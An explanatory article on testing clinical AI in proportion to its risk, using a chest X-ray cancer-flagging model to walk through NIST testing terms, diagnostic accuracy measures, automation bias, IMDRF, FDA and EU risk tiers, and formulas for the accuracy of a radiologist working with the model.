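# Testing clinical AI in proportion to its risk, with the human reviewer counted as part of the system

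## Terms, measures and what counts as the system

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) assess whether an AI system meets its specification and does its job in use. A model used to flag suspected cancer on chest X-rays is one clinical tool that needs TEVV. The model gives each image a score between 0 and 1, the software flags any image whose score passes a threshold, and a radiologist looks at the image and decides whether the patient needs a scan. A missed cancer may go untreated for months, and a false alarm sends a healthy person for a scan, causing worry and exposing them to radiation.

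The amount of evidence a hospital should want before using a clinical AI tool depends largely on how much harm the tool's errors could do, and regulators sort tools into risk tiers on roughly that basis. The hospital also has to decide whether to test the model alone or a radiologist working with the model, because the two can give quite different results.

### Evaluation, verification, validation and testing

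People often use the four words in TEVV interchangeably. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes between them in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard.

Evaluation is any attempt to determine whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria, provided that the evaluator has defined and documented both the criteria and the method. Verification is evaluation against the specification. If the maker of the X-ray tool promised a hospital that it would flag at least 90% of cancers on a certain kind of image and return each result within a minute, verification means testing whether it does. Validation is evaluation against the intended use, meaning the stated purpose, users, patients and setting. For the X-ray tool, this means testing whether it helps the hospital's own radiologists find cancers among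 the patients the hospital actually sees. A tool can pass verification and fail validation, for instance because the specification assumed a different make of scanner, or because flags come up so often that the radiologists stop looking at them.

NIST treats testing as one of many methods of evaluation. A test is a strictly specified, repeatable procedure that measures a particular characteristic, so scoring the model on 1,000 images with known diagnoses is a test. Interviewing radiologists about whether the flags make sense to them is an evaluation but not a test in this sense.

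Verification needs little more than the specification and the product. Validation, NIST points out, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the user. One party rarely has all of that knowledge, because a developer understands the model but may not know how a customer will use it, while the customer knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. So a hospital probably cannot leave validation entirely to the manufacturer.

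These definitions are still proposals. NIST took comments on the outline until September 2025 and plans to turn it into a "zero draft", a full text that it would give to private-sector standards bodies as the starting point for a voluntary standard. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed the TEVV document as an outline, although it had released a companion draft on documenting models and datasets that month. In the slide deck *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who heads NIST's AI standards group, also describes staff as still developing the outlines into full text. The wording could change again once outside committees take it over. The definitions of verification and validation are the least likely to change much, since NIST took them from ISO 9000, an established international standard on quality management.

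NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for planning evaluations. NIST published it on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 6 October. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". A hospital with the X-ray tool would start by stating what it wants to learn, perhaps whether its radiologists find more early cancers without recalling many more healthy people. It would then choose measures, build the tests, run them, and work out what the results support and what they leave open.

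This process produces an assessment called a "TEVV-Athlon". It consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the X-ray tool, a session in which radiologists read a fixed set of images might serve as an Event, software that records their changes of mind as a Tool, and the handling of wrong flags as a Block. The framework has no standard list of tests to pass. Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes this and points to the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Because of this flexibility, two hospitals could follow the framework faithfully and get results that nobody can compare.

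NIST published a newer draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now write in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Uplift usually means how much access to an AI system changes what people can do, so measuring it is close to asking what a radiologist gains from an AI system's flag.

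### Why the radiologist belongs inside the system

A patient's care depends on the radiologist's decision. Suppose two hospitals install the same X-ray model and see similar patients. At one, the radiologists dismiss most of the model's flags because they have had so many false alarms. At the other, they act on nearly all of them. A test of the model alone would produce the same figures for both hospitals, but the first would miss cancers that the model had found and the second would order unnecessary scans. If the model is intended to help a radiologist decide, a study that measures only the model's output has not validated that use.

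NIST makes a similar point with a security example. An organisation that examines only the model when assessing an AI system's security learns little about the system, because it hasn't assessed the infrastructure around the model. NIST also cautions that a system that works well in one evaluation may perform differently where people or organisations interact with it differently.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which regulators from several countries try to align their approaches, issued a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* in April 2026. In this draft, external validation tests whether a model's performance holds up beyond the training environment, for example on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Clinical evaluation covers the entire medical device, "including the intended user and workflow".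 Where a device supports or influences a human decision, the IMDRF asks manufacturers to consider studies that explicitly assess the performance and safety of the human-AI team. This is not a requirement, and the IMDRF says the document is neither regulation nor guidance.

The output shown to the user is also part of the device. In the IMDRF draft's example, a thermometer could use the same underlying model to report a temperature in degrees, a category such as "normal" or "fever", or a positive or negative result. The X-ray model could likewise supply a score, a flag, an outline around a suspicious spot or a draft report. A radiologist may react differently to each, so evidence about one display does not necessarily apply to another.

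Some useful studies leave the reviewer out on purpose. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on current patients' data but hides its output from the people treating them. This can test whether the tool works with the local scanners and patients, at little risk to anyone. Since radiologists don't see the model's flags, the trial can't show how they would respond to them.

A full evaluation therefore compares three ways of deciding the same case: the model alone, whose output stands as the decision; the clinician alone, where the radiologist reads the image without the output; and the assisted clinician, where the radiologist has both. If the assisted clinician does better than the clinician alone, the tool has helped. If the assisted clinician also does better than the model alone, the result is called complementarity. This is harder to achieve, and researchers cannot detect it without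 measuring how the model performs alone.

However, "assisted" can describe several different jobs. As first reader, the radiologist studies the image and records an opinion before seeing the software's output, which is then used to catch mistakes. As second reader, the radiologist reads the whole image after the model has processed it, with or without seeing the output, and the hospital needs a rule for disagreements. As approver, the radiologist receives a draft report and signs or corrects it, so the easiest course is to accept the draft. Finally, a hospital can let the software settle most images and refer only some to the radiologist, who never sees the rest and so cannot correct errors in them. A result from one of these arrangements is weak evidence about another, even with the same model and the same radiologists.

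### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Both need a reference standard, a better way of establishing the truth, such as a biopsy or a year of follow-up. When the tool is compared only with another imperfect judgement, evaluators often do the same calculations but call the results positive and negative percent agreement.

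A radiologist looking at a flag wants to know how likely the patient is to have cancer. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all the people examined who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are free of it. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% reads 1,000 images in each of two settings.

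| | Screening, 2% have cancer | Specialist clinic, 20% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 18 of 20 | 180 of 200 |
| Cancers missed | 2 | 20 |
| False alarms | 98 of 980 | 80 of 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 18 of 116 (16%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |
| Negative predictive value | 882 of 884 (99.8%) | 720 of 740 (97%) |

With the same model, about one flag in six is correct in screening, compared with about two in three in the specialist clinic. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may also differ between settings, because cancers in a screening population tend to be smaller and harder to see.

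Accuracy, the share of all images with a correct output, can mislead when a disease is rare. The model in the table is right on 900 of the 1,000 screening images. Software that never flagged anything would be right on 980 but would find no cancers.

If the hospital in the screening column sent only the 116 flagged images to a radiologist, it would save much reading time, but no radiologist would see the two missed cancers. The sensitivity of the whole arrangement therefore could not exceed 90%, however good the radiologist was.

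### Area under the curve and the Brier score

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold for flagging an image. A lower threshold catches more cancers and raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate at each threshold gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over all thresholds. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

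Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two images with cancer, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three images without. These form six pairs of one image with cancer and one without. The image with cancer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all five are divided by ten, it stays at 0.83, although the software would now report a 9% chance of cancer where it used to report 90%. The Brier score does reflect this kind of error. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for none), and lower is better. For the original scores it is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 5, or about 0.17. After the division by ten it rises to about 0.35, worse than the 0.24 from assigning every image the average risk of 40%. But Brier scores are hard to compare between groups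 of patients. Where only 2% have the disease, a constant prediction of 2% scores about 0.02, yet it doesn't help the radiologist identify who is ill.

### Catch rate, keep rate and automation bias

Two further measures describe what happens after the output reaches the reviewer. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that still lead to a right final decision. The keep rate is the share of right outputs that lead to a right final decision. Joint performance is the average of the two rates, weighted by the shares of wrong and right outputs respectively.

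In the earlier example of 1,000 screening images, the model is right on 900 and wrong on 100. Reading without the model, the radiologist might be right on 855 of the 900 and 80 of the 100. With the flags on screen, those figures would become 885 and 70, giving a keep rate of 98% and a catch rate of 70%. Compared with reading alone, the radiologist would gain 30 right decisions on images the model got right and lose 10 on images it got wrong.

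Whether that is a good trade depends on which decisions were involved. Nine of the ten losses might be false alarms that the radiologist would have dismissed without the AI, and the tenth might be a cancer that the radiologist spotted but then dismissed because the AI didn't flag it. If the radiologist also failed to spot the other cancer the AI missed, the catch rate would be 70 of 98 for false alarms and 0 of 2 for missed cancers. The overall figure of 70% doesn't show this difference, so it makes sense to report the two kinds of error separately.

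Agreement between radiologist and model is a poor substitute for either rate. A radiologist who copied every output would have 100% agreement and a 100% keep rate, but a catch rate of zero. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue for this reason that neither agreement nor stated trust shows whether people relied on the advice when they should have. They call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

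*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a closely related scheme that also takes account of the person's first opinion. It sorts the cases in which that opinion and the advice differ into four outcomes, according to which of them was right and whether the person switched. In the example, the radiologist's first opinion was right and the model's output wrong on 80 images. The radiologist kept that opinion on 70 of them, a relative self-reliance of 87.5%. The first opinion was wrong and the output right on 45 images, and the radiologist switched on 30, a relative AI reliance of 67%. The remaining 875 images can't be used to measure reliance because the first opinion and the output agreed, so a study with 1,000 images may have only 125 that can.

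The first opinion also makes it possible to detect automation bias, which the IMDRF draft defines as a tendency to rely on automated systems over one's own knowledge or skills. The radiologist failed to correct 30 of the model's 100 errors. On 20 of these, the radiologist would have been wrong anyway, perhaps because the images were hard. Only the other 10, where the radiologist abandoned a correct opinion for the model's wrong output, point to automation bias. If a study reports a low catch rate without an unaided reading for comparison, readers cannot tell whether the missed errors reflect automation bias or mistakes the radiologist would have made anyway.

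Getting that first opinion may change the behaviour under study, because someone who has already committed to an answer may be less inclined to follow a flag than someone who sees it from the start. Raees and Papangelis count 20 experiments that asked for an answer before showing the advice and only 4 that showed the advice from the start (some used both). The participants were novices in 20 of the 22, so the figures may not transfer to radiologists. Reliance can also change with experience. The IMDRF draft lists verification fatigue and the gradual loss of clinical knowledge among the risks of working with AI, and warns that such risks may develop over time and go undetected in testing or early use.

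## How risk tiers are set and what testing the rules ask for

Regulators assign a tool to a risk tier based largely on its intended use, so the manufacturer's description of the tool matters a great deal. The tier affects who checks the evidence before the tool goes on sale and how much evidence they expect. The US and the EU have different rules, but both have drawn on a scheme that the IMDRF published in 2014.

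### The IMDRF's four categories

The 2014 scheme covers software that is itself a medical device, not software that controls a machine such as a pacemaker. It sets risk tiers by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to decisions about care.

A condition is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if accuracy matters mainly to avoid unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or if timely treatment is important to prevent lasting harm but a short delay is usually tolerable. Other conditions are non-serious.

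The software's output counts as treating or diagnosing if a person or another device will act on it immediately or soon. It counts as driving clinical management if it aids a diagnosis or treatment decision, or identifies early signs of disease to guide the next step. It counts as informing clinical management if it only sets out options or gathers information, without triggering action in the near term.

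| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV, the highest, includes software that analyses brain scans to determine whether a stroke comes from a clot or a bleed, because doctors must act within minutes and a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient who is bleeding. The X-ray tool is probably in category III, since lung cancer is life-threatening but the flag only helps a radiologist decide who needs a scan. A program that analyses heart-rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat would usually be in category II.

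These placements involve some judgement. A manufacturer could argue that suspected cancer on a routine X-ray is serious rather than critical, because a few days' delay rarely changes the outcome, and that would put the tool in category II. The same model, used for the same disease, would move up to category IV if the manufacturer offered it as a replacement for the radiologist's reading.

The scheme considers how much harm an error could do, but not how often the software makes one. A model that finds 70% of cancers is in the same category as one that finds 99%. The scheme also considers who uses the software. If lay people use it for a serious condition without a specialist's support, the IMDRF treats the condition as critical, which raises the category by one level.

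A 2025 IMDRF document on characterising medical device software extended this work to software inside other devices. It calls for a fuller description of what the software does, who uses it and how a failure could lead to harm, but doesn't replace the four categories with a new table. IMDRF (2026) lists the EU, China and Australia as following the 2014 scheme in full, and the US, the UK, Canada and Japan as following it in part. The US reports that it follows the 2025 document in full.

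### The evidence expected for each category

In its 2017 guidance on clinical evaluation, the IMDRF asked manufacturers for three kinds of evidence. Evidence of a valid clinical association shows that the output corresponds to the condition in question, for instance that the kind of shadow the X-ray model detects is a sign of cancer. Analytical validation shows that the software turns its input into the right output accurately and reliably. Clinical validation shows that the output is clinically meaningful for the patients and purpose the manufacturer intends.

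This framework applied to all four categories, but the importance of independent review was the main difference between them. Independent reviewers of the evidence were people who had no significant part in developing the software and nothing to gain from it. Their review mattered most for categories III and IV, while a manufacturer could more reasonably rely on its own assessment for category I. The guidance did not set a sample size or require a particular type of trial for each category.

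The FDA adopted this guidance in 2017 and withdrew it on 7 January 2026, according to the legal commentary *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (Mondaq, 2026). The withdrawal did not affect the IMDRF's own document, which the IMDRF still cites in its April 2026 draft on AI. The IMDRF's September 2026 report still lists the US as having implemented the guidance, but members supply their own entries, so the US entry may be out of date.

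### Device classes and exempt software in the United States

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Most class I devices, which carry the least risk, can go on sale without FDA review. Most class II devices need a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can instead take the De Novo route, which creates a class I or II category that later products can use.

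Software that marks suspicious areas on an image for a radiologist is generally in class II, and so is a system the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the images. A tool's US class is therefore a poor guide to how much it depends on human review. The FDA can add special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device, and these may show more about the testing it expected.

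Some software escapes these classes altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* and Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* set out:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
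- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It allows the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The X-ray tool fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, so it remains a device no matter how carefully radiologists check it. A program that suggests drugs from a patient's diagnoses and laboratory results might meet all four criteria. If it did, its developer would not need to show the FDA any test results.

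On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these criteria. Software that gives one specific output or instruction fails the third criterion, because the FDA regards it as going beyond support. The agency now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion" when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means the software may still legally be a device, but the FDA does not plan to enforce the device requirements. Examples in Mondaq's account include software that recommends a particular antibiotic from a patient's history and software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's findings on an image. The discretion would not cover the antibiotic software if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

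The FDA also removed two passages from its discussion of the third criterion. According to Mondaq, these covered the level of automation, including automation bias, and whether the professional has to decide quickly. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* explains that the FDA now considers time-critical use under the fourth criterion, because a professional with too little time to consider other information is more prone to automation bias. An urgent recommendation can therefore still make software a device, but no longer does so almost automatically.

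Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation" and promote innovation. The revision also has a clinical case. If only one antibiotic suits a patient, a rule that favours lists of options encourages developers to add worse ones. A doctor may be able to check a single suggestion against the patient's allergies and test results in seconds. The revision could also let FDA staff spend their time on riskier products.

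But a single recommendation gives the clinician nothing to compare it with, and may be easier to accept without much thought. The FDA has also relaxed what developers must explain. A summary of the software's general approach is enough if the intended user can understand the basis of the recommendation. A doctor who could understand that basis may still not have time to check it. The FDA issued the revision without seeking public comment first, so critics had no formal chance to raise this concern beforehand. The leniency seems easier to defend when a clinician can check the advice against a few familiar facts than when a program weighs dozens of variables, even if its explanation is clear.

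### What the FDA's draft asks of the human-AI team

For software that still counts as a device, the most detailed US advice on testing is FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on 7 January 2025. It adopts an international principle that when a person is involved in the decision, developers should focus on the human-AI team, not only on the model in isolation.

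The FDA describes a range of devices, from fairly autonomous systems to aids that leave the interpretation and final decision to a clinician. A study of a more autonomous device may focus on whether the model's output matches the expected output. A study of an aid may need to test whether the intended users perform at least as well with the device as they do alone or with another device. Some products may need both kinds of study.

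The draft is more specific about medical imaging. Reader studies, in which clinicians judge cases with and without the model, are typically the main performance test for decision aids. So the maker of the X-ray tool could not normally rely on the model's sensitivity alone, and would have to show how well radiologists perform when they use its flags.

The draft also covers whether people can use the device properly. If doing a task wrongly or failing to do it could cause serious harm, the manufacturer should carry out formal human factors validation, which means testing how representative users interact with the finished device. For other devices, the FDA suggests usability testing where the manufacturer relies on users' understanding to control a risk. The agency points out that users may be unable to verify a complex neural network's output even with full information about its inputs and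 weights. It also cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

Several recommendations aim to keep a study from overstating the model's performance. The manufacturer should set its protocol and analysis plan in advance, keep the test data from the developers, and report results for relevant patient groups and equipment types. A single test site is generally not enough, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

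The FDA also wants manufacturers to examine the images that their software rejects as too poor to read. Suppose the X-ray software rejects 10 of 100 images with cancer and flags 81 of the other 90. Its sensitivity is 90% on the images it accepts, but would be 81% if the rejected images were counted as missed cancers. The FDA recommends this sort of worst-case analysis.

None of this is binding. FDA guidance normally contains recommendations, and this document is not yet final. In fiscal 2026, the FDA placed finishing it on the "B-list" of lower-priority work. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to its top priorities for fiscal 2027. The fiscal 2027 list came out on 1 October 2026 and covers the following 12 months, so the final version could arrive as late as September 2027.

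The FDA is also considering a different approach for generative AI, which produces text or other content. Its August 2026 discussion paper would rate risk on two scales (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The first covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The second covers what the software does, from giving information, to directing an action, to taking an action under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, compares this to the usual method of estimating the severity and probability of harm. As autonomy increases, human oversight decreases and a wrong output becomes more likely to harm someone.

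This approach would test AI devices much as medicine assesses its trainees. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes it as "competency-based". A device would first take benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge and safety, then undergo clinical confirmation, perhaps using real patient inputs, silent trials or prospective studies. Lenz notes that these stages are essentially verification and validation under new names, and that the FDA's paper leaves open how developers should set the acceptance criteria. The FDA says the paper is for discussion only and does not propose a policy change. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

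### Device classes and the AI Act in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts software by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with III the highest. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible decline. For class IIa and above, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an organisation that national authorities have designated to assess devices, before the product goes on sale.

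The EU's guidance links Rule 11 to the IMDRF's 2014 table. The guidance puts software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition in class III. Software that drives the management of a critical condition, or that diagnoses or treats a serious one, is in class IIb, and the remaining combinations of software role and condition are in class IIa. On this reading, the X-ray tool belongs in class IIb, partly because a radiologist makes the final decision. A literal reading of Rule 11 could put the tool in class III, because a missed cancer can be fatal.

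Manufacturers of devices in every class must carry out a clinical evaluation, with evidence suited to the device and its risks. For software, EU guidance follows much the same three-part structure as the IMDRF's 2017 document, so the FDA's withdrawal of that document has little direct effect on a manufacturer selling in Europe.

The EU's AI Act also classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. This will include most diagnostic AI, since little of it falls into class I. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. They must also test their systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance.

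Article 14 of the Act requires a manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. The Act separately requires organisations using the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

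Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require a comparison between clinicians working with and without AI. A manufacturer of the X-ray tool might try to comply with a warning about automation bias, a training course and a button for dismissing flags. These measures would make oversight possible, but they wouldn't show how many of the model's errors radiologists correct. A strict assessor could reasonably ask for that evidence, because the article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively".

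The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, as part of the Digital Omnibus amendments. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain recruitment systems, the duties would apply from 2 December 2027. Manufacturers should check the consolidated legal text before planning around the later dates. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed changes to the medical device rules that would remove most of the Act's direct high-risk duties from medical devices.

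### Judging whether measured performance is adequate

These tiers don't determine whether a particular result is good enough. The IMDRF suggests in its April 2026 draft that manufacturers consider the condition, the clinical workflow, and the usefulness, importance and autonomy of the output.

A sensitivity of 90% might be acceptable for a minor skin complaint but not for a disease that kills quickly if doctors miss it. The IMDRF asks in particular whether earlier screening or later confirmation in the workflow can catch errors. With the X-ray tool, a follow-up scan would correct many false alarms, but a patient whose cancer both the model and the radiologist missed would never be sent for the scan. A later check may therefore justify accepting more false alarms, but not more missed cancers.

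Autonomy matters most when an output can start treatment with no further clinical oversight. The IMDRF's example is automated insulin delivery, where a model's glucose estimate can help determine a dose. A study of such a device may need to examine whether the patient's health improves, while a study of cancer detection software may focus on whether the output is accurate and clinically useful.

The IMDRF adds that the judgement becomes harder when a tool is used repeatedly on the same person. If a healthy person has an X-ray every year, and the model has a specificity of 90% and makes independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. If old scars trigger the model every time, false alarms will be concentrated in fewer people.

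The draft also links the type of study to the tool's risk and intended use. Studies can range from retrospective ones with a sound reference standard, through silent trials and simulations, to prospective ones in the intended setting. The draft does not specify which tier needs which design, and it only asks manufacturers to consider studies of the human-AI team. A manufacturer could point to a radiologist in the workflow as a reason to accept lower model performance, then consider a study of that radiologist using the tool and decide not to run it.

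### Human review as a safeguard that needs evidence

That possibility exposes a gap in several of the rules, which treat software as less risky partly because a human reviews its output. Under the 2014 scheme, the X-ray tool is in category III instead of IV because a radiologist makes the diagnosis. The EU's guidance gives a similar reduction. In the US, the exemption for decision support software depends on a professional being able to review its advice, and the FDA's discussion paper treats supervised action as less risky than autonomous action.

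How much human review reduces harm depends on the catch rate, the share of the model's errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the model misses 10 of 100 cancers. If radiologists find 8 of those 10, 2 cancers remain undetected. If they find only 1, 9 remain. The tool would have the same intended use, model and risk tier in both cases. How well radiologists read ordinary images isn't a safe basis for estimating the catch rate, because the cancers that the model misses may be small or faint ones that people tend to miss too.

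ISO 14971, the main international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to verify that their risk controls are effective. If the maker of an infusion pump relies on an alarm to prevent overdoses, it has to show that the alarm works. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that relies on radiologists to catch a model's errors should show that they do so under realistic conditions. The IMDRF comes close to this position when it says usability work should validate the controls for risks such as automation bias.

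One objection is that society has already checked the reviewer. Radiologists train for years, pass exams and need a licence, and patients can sue them for negligence. Regulators don't ask the maker of every blood test to prove that doctors will interpret each result sensibly. Requiring a new study of clinicians for every piece of software would be expensive and could delay tools that would help patients.

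This reply has some merit. Training is good evidence that a radiologist can read an X-ray, and a doctor who receives a familiar type of recommendation can often check it easily. A pharmacist comparing a suggested dose with a standard table probably doesn't need a trial to show that the check is worthwhile. For low-risk tools of this kind, professional competence plus some usability testing may well be enough.

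But a licence is mainly evidence of how well a clinician works alone, while the safeguard is a clinician working with the model. In the earlier worked example, seeing the flags led the radiologist to make ten fewer correct decisions on images that the model got wrong. An examination without the model would not have detected that loss. Experience with other tests may not carry over either, because a model can make unfamiliar mistakes and give no usable sign of when it is wrong. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA's concerns about generative AI include fabricated output that looks authentic to users.

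Liability gives clinicians a reason to be careful, but it does not give them more time or make a faint cancer easier to see. It may also lead radiologists to order scans they consider unnecessary, because wrongly dismissing a flag leaves a record that they overruled the software. Lawsuits are a poor way to find out how often a safeguard fails, because they come after the harm and many errors never lead to one.

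A reasonable compromise is to ask what tier the tool would be in if nobody reviewed its output. If the tier would stay the same, the reviewer's performance hardly affects it, although that performance may still matter for showing that the tool is useful. If the tier would rise, as it would for the X-ray tool, the manufacturer is relying on the review for the lower tier and should provide evidence of the review's effect. That evidence should be strongest where errors are most dangerous and where reviewers have the least time or independent information to spot them.

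This approach is hardest to apply to US decision support software. The fourth criterion is that a professional can review the basis of a recommendation, but software that meets all the criteria does not go to the FDA, so the agency never tests whether professionals actually review it. A hospital that wants evidence that they do will have to ask the developer for it or collect it itself.

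## How to calculate the performance of a clinician working with a model

A hospital that wants to know what its reviewers add can start from three numbers: the model's accuracy (p), the keep rate (k) and the catch rate (c). Joint accuracy is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often the model is right and how often it is wrong:

joint accuracy = p × k + (1 − p) × c

This holds for any clinician and any model, as long as all three numbers come from the same cases.

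Suppose the X-ray model is right on 90% of images, and a radiologist working alone is right on 75%. If the keep rate is 88% and the catch rate is 30%, the joint accuracy is 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.822, or 82.2%. The pair is 7.2 percentage points more accurate than the radiologist alone and 7.8 points less accurate than the model alone. A hospital that only compared its radiologists with and without the tool would see an improvement and not learn that the model is more accurate on its own.

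### Rescued and spoiled cases

The pair beats the model if p × k + (1 − p) × c is greater than p, which rearranges to:

(1 − p) × c > p × (1 − k)

The left side is the share of cases in which the clinician corrects the model's error. The right side is the share in which the model was right but the clinician's final decision is wrong. In 1,000 images, the radiologist corrects 30 errors and introduces 108, which leaves 78 more wrong decisions than the model would have made alone.

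With a catch rate of 30%, the pair would outperform the model only if the radiologist wrongly changed fewer than 30 of the model's 900 right outputs, which means a keep rate above about 96.7%. Raising the catch rate alone would not be enough, because a radiologist who caught all 100 errors but still had a keep rate of 88% would bring the pair to 0.892, just below the model's 0.900.

This test has a simpler version for yes-or-no decisions. Overruling the model always turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, so clinicians must be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. The radiologist here overrules the model 138 times and is right in 30 of those cases, or 22%.

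Joint accuracy depends on which of the model's outputs people overrule, as well as how many. In a worked example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a model is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, so joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33% to 100%. In the X-ray example, 138 well-chosen overrules would give 0.962 and 138 badly chosen ones 0.762.

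Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general result for yes-or-no decisions. They assume that clinicians never abandon an answer that the model shares. The pair then beats both the clinician and the model exactly when the clinician is right in most of the disagreements where the clinician's answer is final, and the model is right in most of those where the model's answer is final.

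They apply this to seven earlier studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. Five of the studies used simulated AI advice, and the other two, on spinal X-rays and bowel lesions, used a real system. The last two columns add up the relevant counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Pair | Rescued | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 203 | 249 |
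| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 72 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 55 | 25 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 414 | 702 |
| Small bowel inflammation | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 339 | 360 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 546 | 360 |
| Bowel lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1,199 | 424 |

In three of the seven studies, clinicians working with the model did better than either alone, and the clinicians alone were slightly better than the model. In the other four, the model alone was better than the clinicians alone, and clinicians working with it changed more correct outputs to wrong ones than they corrected. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it. Part of the pattern may just be arithmetic, since a model that is right 90% of the time produces nine correct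 outputs that a clinician could wrongly change for every error they could fix. Seven studies of different tasks can't separate the two explanations.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern across many fields. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, on average, human-AI combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combinations did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

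### What a better model adds

If the keep and catch rates stay the same, each extra point of model accuracy adds k − c points to joint accuracy. In the X-ray example that is 0.58 points, so improving the model's accuracy from 90% to 95% would raise joint accuracy by 2.9 points.

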